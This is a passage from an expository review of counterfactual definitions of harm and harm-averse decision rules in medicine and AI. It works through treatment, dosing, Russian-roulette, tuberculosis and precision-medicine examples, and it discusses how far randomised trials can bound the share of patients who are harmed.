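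The identity requires the same comparison on both sides, which the definition of Beckers and colleagues doesn't provide. With cure as the default, no outcome is better than the default, so nothing counts as a benefit. Benefit minus harm is then −0.16 for Treatment 1 and −0.20 for Treatment 2, although the treatments have the same expected utility. Richens and colleagues give this as one reason to keep but-for comparisons, without which many of their theorems fail.

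The identity also explains why someone who only maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm. Expected utility depends only on the difference between expected benefit and expected harm. Going from Treatment 1 to Treatment 2 adds 0.10 to both, so expected utility stays the same, as it would if both rose by 0.40.

### What it costs to avoid harm

To make harm count for more, Richens and colleagues subtract an extra penalty from utility. Their harm-penalised utility is

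V = U − λh

where U is the utility, h is the harm and λ is the harm aversion. Combined with the identity, this means that an action's expected score is the expected utility of the default, plus the expected benefit, minus (1 + λ) times the expected harm. A decision-maker with λ = 2 will accept one unit of expected harm only in return for at least three units of expected benefit. At λ = 0 the rule is ordinary expected utility, and a negative λ would describe someone who seeks out harm.

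The scores for the running example are:

| Option | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 (0.8 − 0.1λ) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any positive λ breaks the tie in favour of Treatment 1, without reducing survival. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, so Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when Treatment 1 is available. They prove that maximising V never selects a strictly harmful action, because the alternative would score higher.

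The harm-averse rule can lead to more deaths when Treatment 1 is out of stock. The choice is then between Treatment 2 and no treatment, and the rule favors no treatment when λ is above 3. If a doctor follows the rule with λ = 4 and leaves 1,000 patients untreated, 500 of them die, compared with 200 under Treatment 2. Treatment 2 would have saved 400 of the patients who die and killed 100 of those who survive. With other numbers, a harm-averse rule can also prefer, of two treatments, the one under which more patients die.

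The theory does not limit λ to 3. Richens and colleagues treat it as a matter of preference, and in their study of drug doses they use 10 and 100 because, they argue, medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. Either value would rule out Treatment 2 for patients with no other hope.

Beckers and colleagues find the same trade-off in a dispute about precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual patient. Dawid and Senn defend the standard practice of treating whenever treatment raises the average survival rate. Mueller and Pearl want harm to weigh more than benefit, in effect treating only if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. Setting λ = 0 gives the standard practice.

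### If treating nobody harms nobody

Beckers and colleagues object that inaction counts as less harmful than Treatment 2 when no treatment is the default. Their own measure does not have this problem. When all three options are available and cure is the default, leaving everyone untreated harms A, B and E, for an expected harm of 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.46.

Richens and colleagues respond to this objection in their appendices by arguing that doing zero harm doesn't make the default action good, because any action used as the baseline does zero harm compared with itself. They agree that Treatment 2 may be morally preferable when Treatment 1 is unavailable, even though it does some harm, and their rule recommends Treatment 2 for any λ below 3.

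They would also change the default where guidelines require treatment, as in their case of the doctor and the bystander. The table gives the expected harm of each option under their formula for each possible default:

| Default action | Harm of Treatment 1 | Harm of Treatment 2 | Harm of no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |

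This answers the complaint about inaction, since leaving patients untreated becomes the most harmful option once treatment is the norm. But it reverses the preference the approach was meant to explain if Treatment 2 is standard care and Treatment 1 is new. With Treatment 2 as the default, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 − 0.16λ and Treatment 2 scores 0.8, so every harm-averse doctor prefers Treatment 2.

λ measures how much someone dislikes harm only after they have chosen a default, and the default can matter more than λ. Richens and colleagues can say that "harmful compared with what?" has no single answer. That is fair when describing a drug, but a doctor choosing a drug still needs to know which row of the table to use.

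### An assistant that manages an investment

Harm aversion resembles risk aversion, the ordinary dislike of uncertain results, and Richens and colleagues use an example to separate them. Alice invests $80. Her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, so she may well lose money. Her AI assistant can do one of three things:

- multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K
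- make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever return she gets
- cancel the investment and give her back $80.

An assistant that maximises the expected return picks K = 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. Alice's original investment has a variance of 10,000, and the extra $10 doesn't change it. If the multiple is 0.003, the clever trade scores 110 − 30 = 80, and the best multiplication (K of about 1.67) scores 83.3. If the multiple is 0.004, the trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, and cancelling scores 80. No multiple gives the trade the highest score, although it leaves Alice $10 richer whatever the market does. The assistant treats all of the market's swings as if it had caused them, so at the higher multiple it would rather cancel the investment than leave her exposed to them.

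A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. The trade does no harm, so it scores 110 for every λ. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because Alice loses any return above $80. This assistant never cancels, and it makes the trade once λ is above about 11.9.

When λ is below 11.9, though, the assistant picks K = 20. The expected harm of that bet is 19 × $8.33, or about $158, and the expected gain is $1,900. Even with λ = 10, which sounds very cautious, the assistant would take a 16% chance of losing money and make any loss twenty times as large. In this example, harm aversion attributes the right losses to the assistant but doesn't keep the stakes low.

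### Why a record of outcomes is not enough

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, and they prove that no factual objective reliably avoids harm. Penalizing bad outcomes more heavily when they follow a suspect action therefore can't replace counterfactuals. For instance, a hospital could train a system to count a death after Treatment 2 as worse than a death after Treatment 1, but the system still wouldn't reliably avoid harm.

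Two imaginary worlds show how the proof works. One is the running example. In the other, the treatments' mechanisms are swapped, so Treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%, while Treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. In either world, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with each treatment, so a factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both worlds. The hospital's extra penalty for deaths after Treatment 2 favors Treatment 1, which is right in the original world but wrong in the swapped one. Putting the extra penalty on deaths after Treatment 1 instead favors Treatment 2, which is wrong in the original world. With no extra penalty, the objective scores the two treatments equally in both worlds.

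The general theorem covers any factual objective, provided that there are at least two actions besides the default and that the best result of any of these actions beats the worst result of any other. For every such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a strictly harmful policy maximise it. Retraining the system in the changed world doesn't help, because its training data would not reveal the difference.

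This strong result shows only that a bad change exists, not that one is likely. It does not apply to harm-penalised utility because the theorem about V assumes that the decision-maker knows the true causal model after the change. Survival rates are the same in both worlds, so this knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as an understanding of how the drugs act in the body. A system that learned only from records of treatments and deaths could not tell which world it was in, whichever objective it had.

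### A slightly lower dose

Richens and colleagues tested their rule on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took a dose-response model from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five trials that measured symptoms on a standard scale of 30 items, each scored from 1 to 7. Utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero. A dose harms a patient if it leaves their symptoms worse than they would have been without the drug.

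The dose with the greatest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also report that lowering the dose from 19.3 mg can reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect, or halve it while losing 0.2%. Under their formula and parameters, a 17.3 mg dose reduces expected harm by about 77% and the effect by just under 1%, and the 90% reduction requires a dose of roughly 16.3 mg.

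Lowering the dose slightly from the best one loses very little effect because a smooth curve is almost flat near its peak. The same reduction noticeably lowers anything that rises steadily with the dose, whether that is expected harm, the drug's cost or its side effects. This does not apply to a choice like Treatment 2 or nothing, where there is no slightly smaller option.

The percentages also don't show how small the expected harm is. The same formula puts it at about 0.005 points at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points, on a scale from 30 to 210. Cutting that harm by 90% spares the average patient less than 0.005 points, which is why λ has to be as large as 100 to move the dose by 2 mg.

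The model's estimate of harm is probably too low for two reasons. First, it counts only symptoms, not side effects. Second, Crippa and Orsini worked from the average change in each group of patients, so the variation in the model's coefficients describes how average responses differ between trials. Patients within a trial surely differ more than that, and some may do badly on a drug that helps most people. The model includes other random noise, but Richens and colleagues assume that it would be the same for a patient at every dose, so it cancels out of the harm.

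### Steeper prices

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applied a similar penalty to a series of treatment decisions, and the loss of benefit was larger. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Richens and colleagues had already suggested subtracting λh from the reward at every step. Li and colleagues subtract a penalty times the harm rate, the probability that a patient does worse than under a reference treatment. Their main method therefore counts how often harm occurs and ignores its size, though they also define a version that includes size.

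In the first example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Operating on everyone both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only the first time looks like a good tradeoff, because it lowers the total only to 29 and halves the average harm rate, from 1/2 to 1/4.

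Li and colleagues then used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. These are their estimates on the assumption, which no data can check, that a patient's potential outcomes under different drugs are uncorrelated once the program has accounted for the patient's recorded condition:

| Penalty | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
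| none | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

With a penalty of 5, the harm rate falls by 70% and the outcome by 16%. Li and colleagues call the outcome comparable, which seems generous. Most of the loss comes with the smallest penalty, and raising the penalty from 5 to 7 barely lowers the outcome further. The loss is probably larger here because the program has to switch patients between whole drug combinations and cannot reduce a dose slightly.

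Some designers prefer to limit expected harm and do as well as they can within that limit. Li and colleagues show that for a given penalty, there is a limit that leads to the same policy. The limit can be easier to explain to a patient or a regulator than a value of λ. In the running example, with only Treatment 2 available and a limit of 0.05, a hospital could treat half of its patients, chosen at random. The expected harm would be 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and 65% of patients would survive, compared with 80% if everyone were treated.

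*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) applies such a limit to software that helps people classify images. The software narrows the possible labels to a short list, and the person must choose from it. This usually helps, but it harms someone who would have picked the right label unaided and finds it missing from the list. The paper estimates how often this would happen from the answers people give without the software, so the software doesn't have to be deployed first. The estimate assumes that a shorter list never makes a person worse at picking the right label, as long as that label is still on it.

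The study tested the method on blurred photographs that people working alone labelled correctly about 77% of the time. Every version of the software that shortened the lists did some harm. For all five image classifiers tested, limiting the harm to 1% of cases ruled out the list lengths that gave the highest accuracy. The same trade-off between accuracy and harm appeared in a larger set of answers from 2,751 people who had actually used the lists.

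## When avoiding harm leads to worse or circular choices

Following a harm-averse rule sometimes means accepting extra deaths to avoid killing people who would otherwise have lived. Some people will find this acceptable when the killing would be caused by a doctor's drug. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2025) describes a case in which almost nobody would find it acceptable.

### The safer gun

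A player has to choose between two revolvers. The old one, which he will use unless he switches, kills with probability 1/6. The new one kills with probability 1/7. The results are independent, so what the old gun would have done tells us nothing about what the new one would do. That leaves four possibilities:

| Old gun | New gun | Probability | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 | none |
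| dies | lives | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 | saves him |
| lives | dies | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 | kills him |
| dies | dies | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 | none |

Gelman and Mikhaeil apply a version of "first, do no harm" that counts saving a life as a gain of 0.5 and causing a death as a loss of 1. Switching guns has a 6/42 chance of saving the player and a 5/42 chance of killing him, so its expected value is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21. Under this rule, the player should therefore keep the gun that is more likely to kill him.

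Counting harm double corresponds to λ = 1 in the rule of Richens and colleagues, but much milder harm aversion has the same effect. The player switches only if 6/42 is greater than (1 + λ) × 5/42, so he keeps the old gun for any λ above 0.2. With λ = 1, he would also turn down a new gun with a risk of 1/8, 1/9 or 1/10, and would switch only if the risk were below 1/11. With λ = 10, one of the values that Richens and colleagues used for drug doses, the risk would have to be below 1/56.

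Richens and colleagues' theorem about strictly harmful actions does not help here, because the old gun is the default. Its expected harm is therefore zero, and no alternative can have less.

A defender could blame the choice of default. If we compare both guns with not playing, the old one has an expected harm of 1/6 and the new one 1/7. Neither has any benefit, so the new gun is better whatever λ is. The new gun is also better if we use a default utility instead of a default action. If that default is the utility of staying alive and we count only the deaths that the other gun would have prevented, the old gun does harm in 6/42 of cases and the new one in 5/42. The puzzle therefore arises only when the riskier option is the default action. That is an odd default for guns, but a hospital deciding whether to replace a drug would normally treat the drug it already uses as the default.

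### The same odds in a hospital

Gelman and Mikhaeil apply the same numbers to a snakebite that is fatal without treatment. The current antidote works on everyone except the 1/6 of the population with a certain genetic condition. A new antidote works on everyone except the 1/7 with a different condition. The two conditions occur independently. Doctors can give only one of the antidotes, and they don't know who has either condition.

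Out of 42,000 patients, 7,000 die with the current antidote and 6,000 with the new one. Switching saves 6,000 people and kills 5,000 others. Gelman and Mikhaeil think a harm-averse rule is more defensible here than with the guns, because the 5,000 are particular people whose genes determine in advance that the switch would kill them. Changing the gun doesn't harm any identifiable person, since only the spin of the cylinder determines who dies.

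The distinction is real, but it's less clear that it should matter to the patients. Like the roulette player, someone who doesn't know her own genes has a 1/6 chance of dying with the old antidote and a 1/7 chance with the new one. Before any genetic test, all 42,000 patients have the same reason to want the new antidote. A doctor who refuses to give it must be relying on something other than the patients' prospects, such as a special responsibility for deaths that result from changing the treatment.

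### Averaging before comparing

Statisticians usually assume that each person has one fixed outcome under each treatment. For the guns, Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating each potential outcome as random instead. Each player's outcome is then a chance of survival, 5/6 with the old gun and 6/7 with the new one. Switching raises every player's chance by 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42, and nobody loses. This gain is still positive at half weight (1/84), so the same harm-averse rule now leads to the safer gun.

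The two calculations differ only in the order of their steps. The original compares the two outcomes in each possible case and then averages, while the new one averages over the spin of each gun and then compares. The order makes no difference with ordinary expected utility, but it does once harm weighs more than benefit.

Many real cases mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose some headache patients have migraines, and a new drug helps some of the patients with migraines but works less often for those without. Gelman and Mikhaeil would average over luck within each kind of patient and apply the extra weight on harm to the differences between kinds.

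It isn't always obvious which kind of uncertainty is present. In another of their examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it can arrange to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome under either choice is fixed, as with the snakebite, but the customers who would stay don't differ in any relevant way from those who would leave. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat these outcomes as random too, and that the right choice depends on why someone wanted to weigh harm more heavily. So two people could agree on λ and on every probability and still disagree about whether the company should switch.

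Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, object that the remedy has no unique form. Let s be 1 if the player survives with the old gun and 0 if he doesn't, and let t be the same for the new gun. There are two ways to write the value of switching:

- 0.5 if t is greater than s, −1 if s is greater than t, and 0 if they are equal
- 0.5 × (1 − s) × t − s × (1 − t)

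These formulas always agree when s and t are 0 or 1. But if we replace s with 5/6 and t with 6/7, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives −1/21, so they lead to different choices of gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil's own formula gives 1/84, which leads to the same choice as the first.

Koch and colleagues are right that a table of payoffs for life and death doesn't determine how to score a chance of survival. But the second formula brings back the assumption that the two guns are independent, which the remedy was meant to make irrelevant. They also object that the remedy removes the harm aversion altogether. With the guns, the remedy picks whichever has the higher survival rate, as ordinary expected utility does, and that seems to be what most people want from it.

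### Three treatments in a circle

With more than two treatments, avoiding harm can also send a doctor round in circles. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with an invented example about latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. There are six possible outcomes, and the number in brackets is the utility of each:

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average utility |
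|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

The decision rule is to switch treatments if at least as many patients would be better off as worse off. A trial doesn't show exactly how many patients are in each group, but it does narrow the range of possible numbers.

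Take strong antibiotics against no treatment. The only patients worse off are those who would have kept the latent infection and instead develop the extensively resistant kind. Half of all patients develop it. If these include everyone who would have died untreated, the share harmed is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. If they include none of those patients, it's 1/2. The same reasoning gives the other rows, and the last column shows the share better off if outcomes under the different treatments are independent:

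| Comparison | Better off with the first | Worse off with the first | Better off, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics or none | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 58% |
| Weak or strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 58% |
| No treatment or weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 | 69% |

A doctor who follows the rule moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from work on dice that beat each other in a circle. The dice for this example would have the faces 1-4-4-4-4-4, 2-2-2-5-5-5 and 3-3-3-3-3-6.

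The choices are still circular if outcomes under different treatments are positively correlated rather than independent, as one would expect, since healthier patients tend to do better under every treatment. Either of the first two comparisons becomes a tie only if its outcomes are as negatively correlated as possible, so that, for instance, strong antibiotics would cure every patient who would have died untreated.

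The circle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Surviving with a resistant infection instead of dying counts as one benefit, and so does recovering without nausea instead of with it. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which can never produce a circle. But they acknowledge how much the averages depend on the utility scale. A suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments. If the six outcomes, from worst to best, are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the averages are 4.2 for no treatment, 6 for strong antibiotics and 5 for weak ones. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the averages are 6.7, 5 and 5.8, which reverses the ranking.

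### Measuring the size of the harm instead

Richens and colleagues measure harm by its size, so they can escape the circle, but something else goes wrong. This table gives the expected harm of each treatment under their formula, using the original 1-to-6 scale and assuming independence:

| Default | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
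| Strong antibiotics | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Weak antibiotics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0 |

Each treatment's score is 3.5 minus λ times its expected harm. With λ = 0 all three tie, and with any λ above 0 the default scores highest. Two clinics with the same patients, evidence and λ but different standard treatments would each regard the other's standard treatment as harmful.

This rule can't produce a cycle of choices, even if the default changes with every switch. A doctor abandons the current treatment only if the expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times the expected harm. When λ is zero or more, every switch raises average utility, so no series of switches can lead back to the start. Li and colleagues subtract their penalty on the harm rate from the average outcome, so it avoids cycles for the same reason. Cycles are a problem for rules that compare only how many patients gain and how many lose.

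Counting rules also stop producing circular choices once they give harm enough weight. Sawant and Stensrud consider a rule that gives each harm w times the weight of each benefit. If w is above 2, a doctor following the rule never moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics or from strong to weak, however the outcomes are correlated. If the outcomes are independent, a w of 1.4 is enough. In both versions, then, harm aversion leads the clinic to keep doing whatever it did before.

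### Men, women and a drug that kills

The practical dispute is over precision medicine. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) want doctors to consider the chances of benefit and harm separately, not only the difference between them. Suppose 10% of patients in a trial die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%.

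Suppose the drug also relieves pain. Mueller and Pearl think that everyone would take it if it were otherwise inert, but that patients with bearable pain would refuse it if it killed some people and saved others. It's not obvious why they should refuse, since a patient who can't tell which group she belongs to has a 90% chance of survival with or without the drug. Mueller and Pearl's better reason is that if the drug has opposite effects on different people, a relative's reaction may be a clue to one's own, so patients with different clues can reasonably make different choices.

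Their main example is a new drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for women and men. In a later survey, patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug, and 70% of each sex take it. Among the women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't. Among the men, 70% survive whether or not they take it.

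Combining the trial with the survey reveals what the drug does to men:

- Men who avoid the drug and survive are 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. The trial shows that only 21% of men would survive without the drug, so these must be all of them. Every man who chose the drug would have died without it.
- Men who choose the drug and survive are 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. The trial shows that only 49% would survive with the drug, so every man who avoided it would have died if he had taken it.

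So the drug saves the 49% who chose it and survived, and it would kill the 21% who avoided it and survived. The remaining 30% die either way. For women, similar reasoning gives a different result:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| The drug saves them | 28% | 49% |
| The drug kills them | 0% | 21% |
| They survive either way | 21% | 0% |
| They die either way | 51% | 30% |

Based on the trial alone, the share saved could be between 28% and 49% and the share killed between 0% and 21%, for either sex. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a difficult decision. They chose the numbers so that each range would narrow to a single value, and note that real data will usually leave a range.

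### More deaths

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor gives harm three times the weight of benefit (λ = 2 in the notation used so far). The drug benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. Since 49% is less than 3 × 21% = 63%, the doctor withholds it. Of 1,000 men, 210 then survive, compared with 490 if all had taken the drug. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

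Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make the general point in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that choosing treatments by a harm-averse utility is equivalent to minimising deaths subject to limits on how many people the treatment may kill and how many it may fail to save. These limits can never lower the minimum number of deaths and will often raise it, so "in general, more people will die". They say they don't promote either side, but they regard this as perhaps the most serious problem for policymakers.

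Defenders can answer that not all deaths are equal, and that a harm-averse person has already accepted more deaths. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that nobody can check whether the trade was worth making. Almost no patient will learn whether the drug killed her or she would have died of the disease anyway, so nobody can evaluate a harm-averse policy by directly observing its results. In their view, a government that adopts such a policy forces everyone to accept a metaphysical belief that no evidence could confirm.

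They also offer a definition of harm that needs no such belief. Under this definition, a treatment harms a patient if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. They argue that this is closer to medical practice, where a doctor who uses either of two treatments with equal results in trials has met the standard of care, even if some patients would have done better on the other. The definition is a workable standard for judging doctors, but it implies that a drug that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10% harms nobody, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the word.

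### Asking the patient

The easy solution to this example is to let each man choose, but none of these rules requires it. When the men in the survey chose for themselves, 70% survived, compared with 49% if all of them were treated and 21% if none were. A man who wants the drug should have it, because he would certainly die without it, and a man who doesn't want it should be left untreated. Dawid and Senn conclude that doctors should find out the patient's own preference and then maximise his chance of survival given that information. Letting the women choose would be a mistake, because 40% of them survived when they chose for themselves and 49% would have survived if they had all taken the drug.

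Mueller and Pearl also want doctors to look for better information. If a marker could identify the men whom the drug would kill, doctors could treat everyone else and 70% of men would survive. Doctors have a reason to look for that marker if they know that the drug kills 21% of men, but not if they know only that the trial result was 28% for both sexes. This is probably the best argument for estimating harm, and it doesn't require giving harm any extra weight.

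In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud go further and prove that the two kinds of analysis detect harm in the same cases. With both trial and survey data, researchers can show that a treatment kills somebody exactly when they can show that it lowers average survival among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it. In the example, the treatment lowers survival from 70% to zero among the men who would avoid it. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that detecting harm doesn't require counterfactuals.

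That's a real result, but it addresses only whether there is any harm to detect. A doctor who can't learn what a patient would have chosen still has to decide how much a 21% chance of killing him matters, and the two sides disagree about that as much as before.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that anyone could do this analysis in practice, since it requires the people in the trial and the survey to be alike. They point to the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, whose two parts followed nearly identical protocols. Patients in the two parts still differed in important ways at the start, and results for the same drug differed between the parts. A trial and a market survey would surely differ more than these two parts did.

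### A coherent preference

Gelman and Mikhaeil claim that harm-averse rules violate the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the standard test of rational choice under uncertainty. These are four conditions on how someone ranks lotteries:

- For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- The ranking has no circles.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 40% chance of A to a 40% chance of B when the other 60% brings the same thing in both cases, and likewise for other percentages. This is called independence.
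- A small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a strict preference.

Anyone who meets all four acts as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

Koch and colleagues defend harm aversion by redefining the prizes in the lotteries. The roulette player's prize is usually just that he lives or dies. They add which gun he chose and what would have happened with the other one, so he can value "dies, but would have lived with the old gun" differently from "dies, and would have died anyway". The classic theorem applies directly to these longer descriptions, so a player who maximises a harm-averse utility violates none of the four axioms. Ruling out his preference requires a fifth axiom, that outcomes under the options not taken are irrelevant, which the critics accept and harm-averse people reject.

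Independence still rules out some ways of taking account of what might have been. Koch and colleagues argue that one of these is Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy. They imagine one population in which a new treatment would save everyone and another in which it would kill everyone. Treating the first is obviously better than treating the second. By independence, treating a population made up 40% of the first kind and 60% of the second should also be better than treating one made up entirely of the second, but both score zero under their version of the remedy.

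But that result depends on their counting a death under the new treatment as a point for the old one rather than a point against the new one. Gelman and Mikhaeil's own formula gives −0.2 for the mixed population and −1 for the other, which is the order that independence requires.

### What happens to the circle

Koch and colleagues handle the tuberculosis circle the same way. In their framework, giving strong antibiotics when the alternative was no treatment differs from giving them when the alternative was weak antibiotics. The three choices therefore involve six items rather than three, and the six can be ranked without a circle. The circle appears only when someone drops the alternative from each description and tries to form a single ranking of the three treatments. Koch and colleagues call this a menu-dependent projection.

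This removes the contradiction from the theory, but it won't help a patient who actually chooses by comparing two treatments at a time. If outcomes are independent, she would pay a small fee to swap no treatment for strong antibiotics, another to swap those for weak ones, and a third to go back to no treatment, so she would lose three fees and end up where she started.

Koch and colleagues' alternative is to consider all the treatments together and give each a single score, which makes a circle impossible. They acknowledge that the choice between two options can then depend on a third. The tuberculosis numbers show how. Suppose we score each treatment by the probability that it beats each of the others, added up, and assume independence again:

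| Available treatments | None | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None and strong only | 0.42 | 0.58 | – |
| All three | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

With two options the doctor gives strong antibiotics. When weak antibiotics arrive on the market they come last, yet the doctor now gives no treatment at all. This is consistent in Koch and colleagues' sense, but it would be hard to explain to a patient. (Beckers and colleagues discuss another circle, in which many headaches outweigh a death, but that one comes from adding harms across people.)

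### From guns to bail

Koch and colleagues also argue that choosing the riskier option, which looked absurd with the guns, can look reasonable in a different setting with the same probabilities. A judge can release a defendant or impose cash bail, which may mean jail until the trial. Suppose 1/6 of defendants would be rearrested for a new crime if released, and 1/7 if the judge imposed bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 6/42 of cases and causes one in 5/42. A judge might well decide that this small net reduction doesn't justify imposing bail.

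Most people would probably agree with the judge, but not necessarily because of the 5/42. Bail takes money or freedom from people, including those who would not have been rearrested either way. The net reduction in rearrests is only 1/42, so if the burden of bail on the average defendant is more than 1/42 as bad as a rearrest, ordinary expected utility favours release without any extra weight on harm. Koch and colleagues note that an ordinary utility with a large enough penalty for switching would make the roulette player keep the old gun. The snakebite is a better test because the two antidotes differ only in whom they fail to save, and the case for refusing the better antidote is much weaker there.

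Koch and colleagues show that people can be harm-averse without contradicting themselves. They neither show nor claim that anyone ought to be harm-averse. In their view, the decision-maker chooses the utility function and the statistician works out what follows from it. A doctor with λ = 2 who withholds the drug from 1,000 men violates none of the four axioms, even though 280 more of the men die than if she had treated them all. A doctor with λ = 0 is just as consistent, and so is a clinic that keeps the old antidote because it's the old one and would have kept the new one if that had come first.

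## Estimating a harm that no trial can observe

A doctor who gives harm extra weight needs to know how many patients a treatment harms, but she can't learn this even from a perfect randomised trial. The trial assigns the treatment at random, so the two groups differ only by chance, and survival in each group shows how patients in general would do under that option. But each patient is in only one group, so the trial never shows both outcomes for the same person.

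Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from online platforms. Half of the users shown the old version of a product click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked and put off every user who would have. The data would look the same either way, and testing more users wouldn't tell us which happened.

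### How much the trial does reveal

Let Y0 be a patient's outcome without treatment and Y1 the outcome with it, where 1 is survival and 0 is death. The treatment harms patients with Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0. They would survive untreated and die if treated, so their share of all patients can't be larger than either P(Y0 = 1) or P(Y1 = 0).

There is also a lower limit. Patients who would survive untreated either die from the treatment or survive both ways. Those who survive both ways can't outnumber all the patients who survive treatment, so the share harmed is at least P(Y0 = 1) − P(Y1 = 1). It also can't be negative. Together these limits give

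max(0, P(Y0 = 1) − P(Y1 = 1)) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(P(Y0 = 1), P(Y1 = 0))

In the running example, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment. The lower limit is max(0, 0.5 − 0.8) = 0 and the upper limit is min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2, so each treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients, and the trial can't show whether one harms more than the other.

Even the 10% that Richens and colleagues give for Treatment 2 depends on assuming that the drug is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it as patients who would not. The drug harms nobody if it kills only patients whom the disease would have killed anyway, but it harms 20% of patients if it kills only those who would have recovered.

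The share of patients harmed can affect whether a harm-averse doctor gives Treatment 2 when it is the only treatment available. Under the rule of Richens and colleagues, she gives it if the penalty for harm, λ times the share harmed, is less than the 0.3 rise in survival. With λ = 1 she gives it in any case, because the penalty is at most 0.2. With λ = 2 she gives it if the share harmed is 10% and withholds it if the share is 20%, but she cannot learn which share is correct from a trial of this kind, however large.

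### What narrows the range

Dividing patients by covariates, which are recorded characteristics such as age or a test result, can narrow the range. Kallus calculates the limits within each group and then averages them. Suppose a blood test splits the patients in the running example into two equal groups, one with mild disease and one with severe, and everything else about the treatments stays the same. The table shows survival rates and the possible shares harmed.

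| Patients | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Harmed by Treatment 1 | Harmed by Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 90% | 96% | 80% | 0–4% | 10–20% |
| Severe disease | 10% | 64% | 80% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| All | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0–7% | 5–15% |

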